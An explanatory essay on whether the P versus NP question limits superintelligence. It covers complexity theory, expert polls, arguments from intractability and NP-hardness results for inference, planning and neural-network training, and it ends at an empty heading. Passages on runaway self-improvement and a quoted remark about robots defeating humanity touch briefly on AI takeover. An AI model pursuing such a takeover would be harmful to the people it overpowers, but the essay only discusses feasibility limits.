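# Whether the P versus NP question bears on the feasibility of superintelligence

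## What P versus NP asks and what superintelligence means

P versus NP, the most famous open question in theoretical computer science, is roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Superintelligence usually means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Most theorists expect the answer to P versus NP to be no, and some writers infer from this that superintelligence is impossible, or would be only a little stronger than people. Others reply that the question hardly matters, because intelligence works by exploiting structure and settling for good approximations. Much of the disagreement depends on the exact definitions of the terms both sides use.

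### Problems, instances and running time

Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, introduces the subject with an example in which a boss at Meta wants a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can easily check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up each of its 44,850 pairs. The obvious way to find such a list is to try every group of 300, but in a network of a billion users the number of groups has more than 2,000 digits. According to Fortnow, nobody knows a significantly faster method.

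A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. Suppose a teacher wants to split 40 students into compatible pairs. Fortnow (2009), in *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem*, puts the number of possible pairings at more than 300 billion trillion, but in 1965 Jack Edmonds published an efficient algorithm that solves the problem without checking them one by one. If the teacher instead wants groups of three in which everyone is compatible, nobody knows of an efficient algorithm.

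Edmonds also suggested what "efficient" should mean. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The contrast is usually with exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, where each unit added to the input doubles the work. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

| Input size n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
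|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 microseconds | about 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 125 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Forty trillion years is nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

In this field, a *problem* is a general question, and an *instance* is one particular input to it. The friends problem, which theorists call Clique, is whether a given network contains k people who are all friends with one another, for any network and any number k. Facebook's network together with the number 300 is one instance. It matters that k can vary, because if it were always 300, trying all the groups in a network of n people would take about n³⁰⁰ steps, which counts as polynomial time even though no computer could ever finish.

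*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. More exactly, each problem in NP has a fast checking program that accepts some short piece of evidence whenever the answer is yes and accepts none whenever the answer is no. For Clique, the evidence is the list of names. The definition doesn't require short evidence for a no answer, and nobody knows of any for showing that a network has no such group.

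NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself does not need the proposed solution. Nobody knows whether NP also contains problems outside P.

Although P versus NP is restricted to yes-or-no questions, a fast way to answer them can often be used to find solutions too. Suppose a program could quickly tell whether a network contains 300 users who are all friends with each other. If it does, we could find such a group by deleting users one at a time and running the program again after each deletion, putting a user back only if the answer becomes no. After one pass through the whole network, only 300 users remain.

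### Reductions and NP-completeness

The standard example of a hard problem in NP comes from logic. In *SAT*, short for satisfiability, the input is a formula built from variables that can each be true or false, and the question is whether some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. *3-SAT* is the version in which the formula is a string of clauses, all of which have to hold, and each clause offers three terms, of which at least one has to be true. Here is a small instance:

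(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies all three clauses, whatever the value of d. Four variables have only 16 possible settings, but 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰, the number in the bottom right corner of the table. There are cleverer methods than trying every setting, but none is known to run in polynomial time on every formula.

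A fast method for Clique, the problem in the Facebook task, would also solve 3-SAT. A formula with 300 clauses can be turned into a network of 900 users, one for each term of each clause. Two users are friends if their terms come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as "a" and "not a" would. If this network contains 300 mutual friends, they must come one from each clause, and no two of their terms conflict, so setting all those terms to true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any setting that satisfies the formula makes at least one term true in every clause, and picking one such term per clause gives 300 mutual friends. The network therefore contains 300 mutual friends exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

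A translation of this kind, called a *reduction*, is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. It is *NP-complete* if it is NP-hard and is also in NP.

Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. A checking program is a mechanical process, so true-or-false variables can describe what its memory holds at each step, and clauses can enforce that each step follows correctly from the one before. The resulting formula has a solution exactly when the program would accept some piece of evidence. A year later Richard Karp used chains of reductions to show that other problems are NP-complete too. Researchers have since added thousands more, and Karp writes in *P Versus NP* that most combinatorial problems arising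 in practice are NP-complete. Fortnow's 2009 survey lists some from the sciences, including fitting a DNA sequence to a collection of fragments and deciding whether a mathematical statement has a short proof. An efficient algorithm for any one of these problems would give efficient algorithms for everything in NP.

Some NP-hard problems lie outside NP. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is one, because NP contains only yes-or-no questions. Nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a given tour is the shortest, either. Deciding whether there is a tour shorter than 10,000 kilometres is also NP-hard, but it is in NP, and therefore NP-complete, because anyone can check a proposed tour by adding up its length.

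Two larger classes also come up in arguments about machine intelligence. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *EXPTIME* contains the problems that it can solve in exponential time, such as chess on boards of any size. Theorists have proved that some problems in EXPTIME are outside P.

### What theorists expect

The question was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each just released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. But Fortnow, writing on 3 December, did not expect a proof of P ≠ NP itself in a lifetime, "by man or machine".

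The two possible answers require very different proofs. One polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would prove P = NP. A proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every such algorithm, however absurd. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2026) gives a mock example from a colleague. The algorithm computes certain numbers, called eigenvalues, from the table of friendships and reports a group of k friends whenever two eigenvalues at prime-numbered positions in the list differ by more than 1/k. It obviously fails, but a proof has to show that it and every other efficient algorithm fail, whether or not they do anything that resembles searching.

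No one has proved whether P equals NP, but William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled opinion on the question three times. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Gasarch, 2019) reports that 61% of 100 respondents expected P ≠ NP in 2002, 83% of 152 in 2012 and 88% of 124 in 2019. The field probably did not grow more confident over this period, because among respondents who answered yes or no, the share expecting P ≠ NP was 87% in 2002, 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. In 2002, 22 people answered that they did not know, while the 2019 survey offered only yes and no, and every respondent chose one.

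In the 2019 poll, 99% of respondents who had thought seriously about the problem expected P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the rest. The 99% figure warrants a little caution because Gasarch decided who belonged in which group, according to the blog post *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019). Gasarch counts Donald Knuth among the serious dissenters. Knuth commented in the poll that the question concerns only whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, not whether anyone will ever know one.

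Theorists agree much less about what effect an answer would have. They split 58% to 42% in favor of the view that a proof of P = NP would have a big effect on practical computing, and only 19% expected a big effect from a proof of P ≠ NP. Still, 106 of 112 respondents thought the question remained relevant even though programs for solving SAT had become quite good.

### Four conditions in the question

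An algorithm that proved P = NP would have to meet four conditions at once. They are easy to forget when people use "NP-hard" to mean "impossible".

1. It must handle every instance. Theorists call this the worst case, and a single family of inputs on which the algorithm slows down is enough to disqualify it. P ≠ NP would mean that every algorithm for 3-SAT fails or slows down somewhere, which leaves open how often. Some formulas are trivial: if no term contains a "not", setting every variable to true works.

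2. It must answer exactly. A program that reliably turns up 290 mutual friends has not settled whether there are 300, and a tour one percent longer than the shortest is simply a wrong answer to the request for the shortest.

3. It must stay efficient as sizes grow without limit. An algorithm that takes n³⁰⁰ steps passes this test and is useless. One that takes 2 to the power n/1000 fails it, yet at a billion steps a second it would deal with an input of size 20,000 in about a millisecond. Fortnow grants that the formal answer and the practical one could come apart in either direction: P could equal NP by way of an algorithm too slow to use, or P ≠ NP could hold while existing solvers and neural networks cope well with the problems people care about.

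4. It must run on an ordinary computer. The formal definition refers to a Turing machine, a very simple model of computation, but laptops, supercomputers and the chips that run neural networks can do nothing that a Turing machine cannot imitate with a polynomial slowdown. A trained neural network is therefore one more algorithm as far as P versus NP is concerned. Letting the machine flip coins probably changes nothing: 98% of the experts in the 2019 poll thought that random choices add no problems to P, though only 60% of the other respondents agreed. Quantum computers do fall outside the definition, although Fortnow's survey judged them unlikely to solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

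### Superintelligence as a comparison with people

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades, but they don't meet this definition because they can only play chess.

The definition also sets its standard by what people can do. It has no conditions about running times, solving every instance of a problem, or handling inputs of unlimited size. Those same chess programs count as superhuman because they play much better than people, even though they do not play perfectly.

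Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* also covers the opposite case, where nobody can do better than people already do. The entry grades performance in a domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time), strongly superhuman, or optimal, where improvement is impossible. A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every domain. It could not beat a child who plays tic-tac-toe correctly, since correct play by both sides always ends in a draw, but it would still count as a superintelligence because optimal play is enough to meet the definition.

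## The argument that superintelligence would require P = NP

The *intractability argument* goes from the hardness of NP-hard problems to a limit on superintelligence. It has four premises:

1. A superintelligence would have to plan, infer, design and learn on a scale far beyond human reach.
2. Planning, inference, design and learning are NP-hard.
3. If P ≠ NP, nothing can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.
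4. P ≠ NP.

The strong form of the argument concludes that superintelligence is impossible unless P = NP. The weak form concludes only that a superintelligence would face the same computational limits as people and have little advantage over them.

Premise 3 follows from the definitions, as long as "solve" and "efficiently" keep their technical meanings. Nobody has proved premise 4, but most theorists expect it to hold. The argument therefore depends on the first two premises, and on whether "efficiently" means the same thing in an argument about minds as in a theorem. A logistics manager who calls a planning program efficient means that it produces good plans before the trucks leave, whereas premise 3 is about exact answers to every possible instance.

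The weak form also relies on the fact that when the work a problem requires grows exponentially with its size, a much faster machine can solve only slightly larger problems. Suppose the best method for some planning task takes 2ⁿ steps for n decisions, and people can handle at most 50 decisions. A machine a thousand times faster can handle 60, and one a million times faster can handle 70. Gwern lays out the rest of the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* in order to attack it: solving slightly larger problems brings slightly greater rewards, which have small long-term consequences, so even many AIs together would change little.

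The worry is nearly as old as the theory of NP-completeness. In a 1973 survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointing progress on combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows so fast that programs that do well on toy problems fail on larger ones. Lighthill was criticizing the methods of the day and did not derive a limit on all possible machines.

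### Claims that come close to the strong form

No established researcher appears to have argued in print that superintelligence requires P = NP. The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott came closest in a 2012 report, *Theorem (informal statement)*, whose title states that there are no "extendible methods" in David Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. Chalmers, a philosopher, had argued in 2010 that if people built a human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one that is easy to improve, they could soon build something more intelligent.

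McDermott's formal version of "extendible" requires each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, all the solvable instances of an NP-complete problem up to a size that grows with each improvement. This would take P = NP, but a program can become much better than people without meeting that requirement. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough to get past human level, and that more intelligent systems would probably then come up with new methods. According to Chalmers, McDermott was willing to allow hundreds of AIs above human level, but doubted that AI could be as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice.

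Edward Moore Geist, a nuclear security researcher then at Stanford, drew a stronger conclusion from the history of AI, without mentioning P versus NP. Geist's review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2015), describes how researchers in the 1970s and 1980s tried to make programs more intelligent by giving them more knowledge. By the end of the 1980s, mathematical analysis had shown that answering a simple query could take exponential time in the worst case, even with very simple languages for storing that knowledge. Geist infers that a machine might hold far more knowledge than people do, but would take longer and longer to use it. According to Geist, this history suggests that Bostrom's superintelligence is "a practical impossibility".

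The inference ignores the fact that the results concern the worst case. Geist quotes Google's Peter Norvig in support, but Norvig's remark is also about the worst case: no amount of knowledge can solve an intractable problem "in the worst case". A machine whose usual queries are easy would not slow down in the way Geist describes. Geist also points out that Bostrom admits a perfect reasoner, one that makes the best possible use of all its information, would need too much computation for any physical computer. Geist complains that Bostrom's superintelligences seem uncomfortably close to this ideal. That may be a fair complaint about the powers Bostrom gives them, but a superintelligence only has to be much better than people, who are far from perfect reasoners.

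Elsewhere the review makes the weaker claim that the technical hurdles do not prevent human-level AI but will "likely forestall the sudden emergence" of an unstoppable superintelligence, which does not rule out a gradual one.

Arguments closer to the literal claim appear only on internet forums. *The Complexity Cliff*, a post on LessWrong, compares NP-hard search to energy barriers in physics and lists an "AGI plateau" among the consequences.

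### Claims about runaway growth

Several better-known arguments from complexity are about how fast AI would improve, and come from people who expect machines to surpass humans. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), for example, the AI researcher Toby Walsh predicted superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, but gave six reasons to doubt that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. One is computational complexity. Walsh writes that even exponential growth in performance is not enough to run algorithms whose running time grows faster than exponentially.

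If computers double in speed every year, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle an input one unit larger each year. If the algorithm takes 2^(n²) steps instead, going from size 10 to size 11 takes 21 years, and going from 20 to 21 takes 41.

Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory is about the worst case and that heuristics, methods that work well on many instances without a guarantee for all, are often good enough for AI. But heuristics also have limits, and Walsh expects that "even a super-human intelligence" would be unable to solve some classes of problems, even approximately. Walsh is describing limits on what a superhuman intelligence could do, and assumes that one could exist.

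Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claimed in 2015 that if P ≠ NP, some classes of problems will only ever be approximately solvable, and that any improvement will come from "additional hardware resources not higher intelligence". He repeated the claim in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh.

P ≠ NP does not imply that superintelligence is infeasible. It does not rule out better heuristics, or replacing a method that takes 2ⁿ steps with one that takes 2^(n/2), which doubles the size of input that the same hardware can handle. One would expect a more intelligent system to be good at finding such methods. Yampolskiy does not treat complexity as decisive, and thinks a singularity more likely than Walsh does.

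In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam uses a numerical example of diminishing returns to argue against a "hard takeoff", in which AIs design successively better AIs until the process runs away within moments. He supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking until the total reached a doubling.

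These figures come from a simple model in which the difficulty of building an AI is the square of its ability. A human team with an ability of 1 builds an AI with an ability of 2. That task has a difficulty of 2² = 4, so a designer can handle 4 units of difficulty per unit of ability. The AI can therefore handle a difficulty of 8 and build a successor with an ability of √8, or about 2.83. That successor can handle a difficulty of about 11.3 and build one with an ability of about 3.36. The sequence approaches 4 but never passes it, because a designer with an ability of 4 can handle a difficulty of 16, which is just enough to build another AI with an ability of 4.

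Naam's argument doesn't depend on P versus NP. A difficulty of n² is polynomial, so growth in this model would stall even if P = NP. The ceiling is also fairly high. In a follow-up post quoted by Gwern, Naam uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do AI research, so a ceiling of 4 means an AI four times as good at that research as the entire team that built the first one. Naam doesn't deny that such machines are possible. The post says that nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy prevents digital minds with human-level or greater reasoning.

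### Claims that hard problems box in any intelligence

Keith Adams published the most recent version of the argument in April 2026, in the essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed. Adams, who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research lab, FAIR, in 2013, objects that people who worry about superintelligence rely on a word with no technical definition. He proposes reasoning from computational hardness instead, because hardness results apply to every possible algorithm, however clever its inventor.

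According to Adams, AIs face hard problems just as people do, and anyone who wants to put obstacles around AI should build them out of such problems, as cryptographers already do. Adams says that no entity, however clever, handles information as easily as people assume when they discuss superintelligence. Adams acknowledges that P ≠ NP is unproved, but adds that all serious people who study the question believe it. That is a slight exaggeration, since Gasarch's poll found a few serious dissenters, including Knuth.

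Adams argues against godlike powers and never says that superintelligence would require P = NP. The argument is probably right, because if P ≠ NP, no machine will have a fast, exact method for every NP-hard problem. But hard problems can limit two competitors even when one is much more capable than the other. The comparison with cryptography also needs more than P ≠ NP, since a code is useful only if breaking it is hard on typical inputs. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* points out that P ≠ NP by itself doesn't establish how common the hard inputs are.

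*Many common problems are NP-hard, and why that matters for AI*, another LessWrong post, bases a version of the argument on everyday tasks. It finds NP-hard problems in scheduling meetings, seating wedding guests, packing suitcases and planning errands, and concludes that even superhuman intelligences will struggle with some of them. In the comments, the author mostly agrees with Gwern's criticisms and describes complexity as a "soft limit in some circumstances".

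### Human brains face the same limits

The simplest objection to the strong form is that people plan, infer, design and learn, presumably without an efficient method for solving NP-hard problems. Someone working by hand through a 3-SAT formula with a few hundred variables will usually do far worse than a laptop. If brains manage without such a method, then human-level thinking doesn't require P = NP, and a machine could do it without P = NP too.

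Even people who think complexity is a serious obstacle to AI accept that a general AI doesn't need a special ability to solve NP problems. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, gives the reason that our brains presumably don't have one. The post argues instead that designing a general AI from scratch may be intractable, and that evolution produced human intelligence only by an extraordinary stroke of luck. Once someone has found a design, though, running it is no harder than running a brain.

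An argument from the limits of computers can go badly wrong if it leaves out the limits of brains. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold notes that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. He infers that people who work at the boundary of what computers can do need never fear a lack of work, at least for now. This would be reassuring only if the problems were easier for people. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern also quotes, says that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains just as much as electronic computers. On his account, robots that wanted to defeat humanity would need only better heuristics than ours, even if imperfect, and not a way to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time.

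A defender of the intractability argument can reply that brains show that human-level ability is possible, but not how far a machine could exceed it. Perhaps evolution has already achieved most of what the limits allow. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original argument. The argument was supposed to derive the limit from P ≠ NP, but that assumption does not imply anything about how close humans are to the limit. To defend the strong form of the argument, one would need other evidence that the limit lies just above the best humans.

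The available evidence points the other way, though not conclusively. Chalmers, answering an argument from computability, notes that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. This also counts against the weak form, because if P ≠ NP, a mouse and Einstein face the same limit, yet nobody would say that Einstein gains little over the mouse. Chalmers also thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting what is possible, but admits he has no conclusive argument. Walsh, more cautiously, sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit, but little reason to think that the limit must be far above it.

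Chess is a useful test case because theorists have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that chess generalized to boards of any size is outside P. Machines play ordinary chess far better than the best human players, although the weak form's reasoning implies that they should play only slightly better than people. Chess is only one narrow field, but it shows that the hardness of a general problem doesn't by itself keep the gap between people and machines small.

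Groups of people can also do more than any individual. Naam describes corporations as having vastly greater than human intelligence, and gives the example of Intel, where tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores work on better processors. Naam rightly notes that this produced steady progress and no sudden takeoff. But Intel also shows that a group can go well beyond its best engineer without an efficient method for NP-hard problems. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being might be physically impossible, but P ≠ NP does not rule it out, because it would only be doing very quickly what people have already done.

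### What the strong form needs

The strong form works only if a superintelligence's thinking requires meeting all four conditions of the formal question: solving every instance, giving exact answers, handling inputs of unlimited size and using an ordinary computer. If even one isn't required, P ≠ NP alone doesn't show that this thinking is impossible.

The everyday examples in *Many common problems are NP-hard, and why that matters for AI* show how easy it is to overlook the conditions for NP-hardness. The post describes someone with eight errands around town and a route that takes three hours to drive, and says that finding out whether a better route exists requires exponential time. But eight places can be visited in only 40,320 orders, and a laptop can check them all in well under a second. The general problem is NP-hard only because it allows any number of stops, while a real task has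 a fixed size.

The post's college registrar, who has to fit courses into a timetable without clashes, also needs only a timetable for this year's students, not a method for every instance. Some colleges might happen to produce a very hard instance, but the strong form would need such instances to occur throughout planning and design, and to be unavoidable when they did. Premise 2 would support that only if "NP-hard" were replaced with a claim about the instances that actually occur.

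As for exactness, one commenter on the post observes that nobody packs a suitcase by writing down the weight and usefulness of every item and computing the best combination. People start packing, and leave something out if it doesn't fit. A machine that packed better than any human would be superhuman at packing even if it never found the best combination. Some engineering and mathematical work does need exact answers, since one false step makes a proof invalid. Even there, a superintelligence could fail on many problems, as long as it found correct answers much more often than people do.

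The condition about ordinary computers is the easiest to accept, since today's AI runs on them. But a machine limited to ordinary computation can still choose which problems to work on, settle for a good answer, or redesign a task to avoid the hard part. In one of Gwern's examples, a warehouse operator can paint lines on the floor instead of building a robot that navigates as well as a person.

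## Which parts of thinking are NP-hard

The second premise of the intractability argument, that planning, inference, design and learning are NP-hard, is based on theorems about formal problems that stand in for kinds of thinking. These problems include computing probabilities from evidence, finding actions that reach a goal, and choosing the weights of a neural network. All of them are hard in their general form, but a thinker may never need to solve them in that form.

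### Inference

A *Bayesian network* is a standard way to represent uncertain knowledge. Each node is a variable, such as whether a patient smokes, has bronchitis or coughs. Arrows run into each node from its parents, the variables that directly influence it, and a table gives the node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others, such as the probability that a smoker who coughs has bronchitis.

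Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, essentially because a Bayesian network can encode a logical formula. The 3-SAT formula used earlier is small enough to show how this works:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

The network below follows the method in Fleck's lecture notes, *Bayes Nets 4* (2020). It has one node for each variable, one for each clause, and two more that combine the clauses.

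| Node | Parents | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | none | 1/2 each |
| C1 | a, b, c | 0 if a and b are false and c is true, otherwise 1 |
| C2 | a, c, d | 0 if a is true and c and d are false, otherwise 1 |
| C3 | b, c, d | 0 if all three are true, otherwise 1 |
| D | C1, C2 | 1 if both are true, otherwise 0 |
| F | D, C3 | 1 if both are true, otherwise 0 |

In effect, four coin tosses set the variables, and F is true exactly when the tosses satisfy the formula. Each of the three clauses rules out a different two of the 16 settings, so ten settings satisfy the formula and the probability of F is 10/16. In general, the probability of F is the number of satisfying settings divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. Anyone who can tell whether this probability is above zero can therefore tell whether the formula can be satisfied.

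The translation has to be fast as well as correct. If one node combined all the clauses, its table would double with each added clause, so the network combines them two at a time. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses then becomes a network whose tables have fewer than 5,000 rows in total.

A polynomial-time inference method that worked on every Bayesian network would therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time. Exact inference is probably harder than 3-SAT, because the probability of F also gives the number of settings that satisfy the formula, and theorists believe counting solutions is much harder than telling whether there are any.

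Inference in Bayesian networks remains hard even when approximate probabilities are enough. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, describes a 1993 theorem by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby about two kinds of approximation. One kind, relative approximation, must be within some factor of the true probability. Such an estimate is zero when the true probability is zero and positive otherwise, so computing one is enough to solve 3-SAT.

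An absolute approximation only has to be within some fixed distance of the true probability, say 0.4. This is easy for the probability of F, because we can toss the coins a few thousand times and count how often F comes out true. It becomes hard when the question includes evidence. Suppose a program could always estimate probabilities to within 0.4, and we use it to estimate the probability that a is true given that F is true. Assume for now that F can be satisfied. If the estimate is above 0.5, the true probability is above 0.1, so some satisfying setting has a true, and we fix a as true. If the estimate is 0.5 or below, the true probability is at most 0.9, so some satisfying setting has a false, and we fix a as false. We then do the same for b, given F and the value chosen for a, and so on. After one estimate per variable we have a complete setting, which satisfies F if any setting does.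 The same procedure works for any error below 0.5.

The reduction turns every formula into a network, but this doesn't make every network hard. The one in the table is easy, since anyone can work through its 16 settings by hand. Inference also takes polynomial time on large networks of certain shapes. One is the polytree, a network with no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows, provided that no node has too many parents. (The network in the table is not a polytree, because a and c are both parents of both C1 and C2.) More generally, a standard algorithm's running time grows only linearly with the size of the network if the network's *treewidth*, roughly how far it is from being a tree, stays below a fixed bound, as Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag explain in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Engineers know this and try to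 give each variable few parents, so the networks people build tend to be easier than the general case.

The difficulty of inference also depends on the probabilities in the network. Huggins reports that in 1997 Dagum and Luby found a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that gives good relative approximations when the conditional probabilities are not extreme. The NP-hardness reduction needs tables full of zeros and ones, or values close to them, to imitate logic. A network about symptoms and diseases may have few such entries, though one about electronic circuits could have many.

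### Planning

In classical planning, the world consists of facts that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it is taken, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions leads from a given starting state to a goal. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. It is therefore at least as hard as anything in NP, and most theorists expect it to be harder. The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions.

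Planning is hard partly because plans can be extremely long. Fifty facts can represent the digits of a binary counter, and if the available actions only let it count up by one, getting from all zeros to all ones takes more than a million billion steps. A computer can still find out whether a plan exists without storing the whole plan. To look for a plan of up to a million steps, it tries every possible halfway state and checks whether each half can be done in at most 500,000 steps, splitting those halves in the same way. It stores only about 20 states at once, but the search may take an enormous amount of time.

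If actions can make facts true but never false, no plan needs more steps than there are facts, and the problem drops to NP-complete. Bylander had to impose much stricter limits to get a polynomial-time method, and called the results "not encouraging" for planners meant to work in every domain. A defender of premise 2 can fairly point out that planning remains hard under many natural restrictions.

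One of the easy cases is a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a classic AI test in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks. The robot can always succeed by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, which moves each block at most twice. Other researchers had shown that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but a robot that only has to get the blocks into the right places doesn't need the shortest plan.

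Bylander also argues that a theory requiring intractable computations cannot explain intelligence, because no intelligent creature has time for them. This is almost the reverse of the intractability argument. On this view, the hardness of general planning is evidence that people do something else when they plan, and a machine could too. Bylander accepts heuristics as a valid approach when partial or approximate solutions will do.

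### Learning

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, by Blum and Rivest, contains the best-known hardness theorem about learning. Their network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, which feed two hidden nodes, and these feed one output node. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs one of two values depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds gives the right output on every example in a training set, even with only three nodes and a number of examples that grows only in proportion to n.

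They also found that the same data can be easy to fit with a different network. In one variant, the output node indicates whether the two hidden nodes have different outputs, and training is again NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single node can classify the same examples correctly if its inputs include the product of every pair of original inputs, which means about 5,000 products for 100 original inputs. Training that node takes only polynomial time, so the hardness came from requiring the three-node network.

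Later results cover networks closer to modern ones, many of which use *ReLU* nodes. These nodes replace negative totals with zero and pass positive ones through unchanged. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that for networks with one hidden layer of such nodes, optimal training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Theorists believe that this is harder than anything in NP. The result holds even with only two inputs and two outputs, but it relies on weights of unlimited precision, and some training sets can be fitted perfectly only with irrational weights. Real computers store each weight in a limited number of bits. With that restriction, training deep ReLU networks is NP-complete, according to *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026). *NP-Hardness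 of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that finding the smallest suitable network can also be NP-hard.

Companies still routinely train enormous networks, partly because they don't need the best possible weights and partly because networks become easier to train when they are larger than the data require. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) gives a short argument for the second point. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and the last hidden layer has 1,000 nodes. If all the earlier weights are chosen at random and kept fixed, the layer's responses to the examples will almost certainly be linearly independent. Fitting the output weights then only requires solving 1,000 linear equations with 1,000 unknowns, which is easy.

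In practice, developers adjust all the weights together by *gradient descent*, a long series of small changes that each reduce the error. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proved that this method almost always reaches zero training error on a network with one hidden layer, if the layer is wide enough and no two inputs are multiples of each other. The proof requires a very wide layer, and doubling the number of examples multiplies the required width by 64, other things being equal.

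Neither argument fully explains why real networks work. Livni and colleagues concede that networks as large as their argument needs would overfit, memorizing the examples and predicting new cases badly. For deep networks of practical size, the evidence that training works comes mostly from experience. *Oracle Separations for RPH* (2025) attributes this success to carefully designed architectures, redundancy, diverse data and many tricks that researchers have developed over decades.

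Other hardness results don't depend on the choice of network. Livni and colleagues describe theorems showing that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict everything that small two-layer networks can compute, even if it can use any other kind of predictor. These theorems support premise 2 better than Blum and Rivest's does, since switching to a larger network does not get around them. But they require cryptographic or similar assumptions beyond P ≠ NP, and they still concern an entire family of functions, so an algorithm could fail on some of those functions and still learn language or physics well.

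### Board games

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess generalized to boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under the basic rule against immediately repeating a position. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest in EXPTIME and lie outside P whether or not P = NP.

People play Go on a board with 361 points, though, and each point is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements, a number with 173 digits. A list of the best move in every possible situation would be finite, and a program that used it would play perfectly. Nobody could ever build the list, but that doesn't follow from the theorem, which is only about how the work grows as the board gets larger.

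In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one, and in 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to none. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and searched only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Nobody has solved Go on the 19 by 19 board, and even superhuman programs still make serious blunders. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, beat a leading program in nearly every game of a series by exploiting a weakness that another computer program had found.

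Bob Hearn had spent a fair amount of time trying to prove a stronger hardness result for Go under a stricter repetition rule, but he wrote on a mailing list that he did not think these complexity issues were "really relevant to computer go".

### Hard families and ordinary cases

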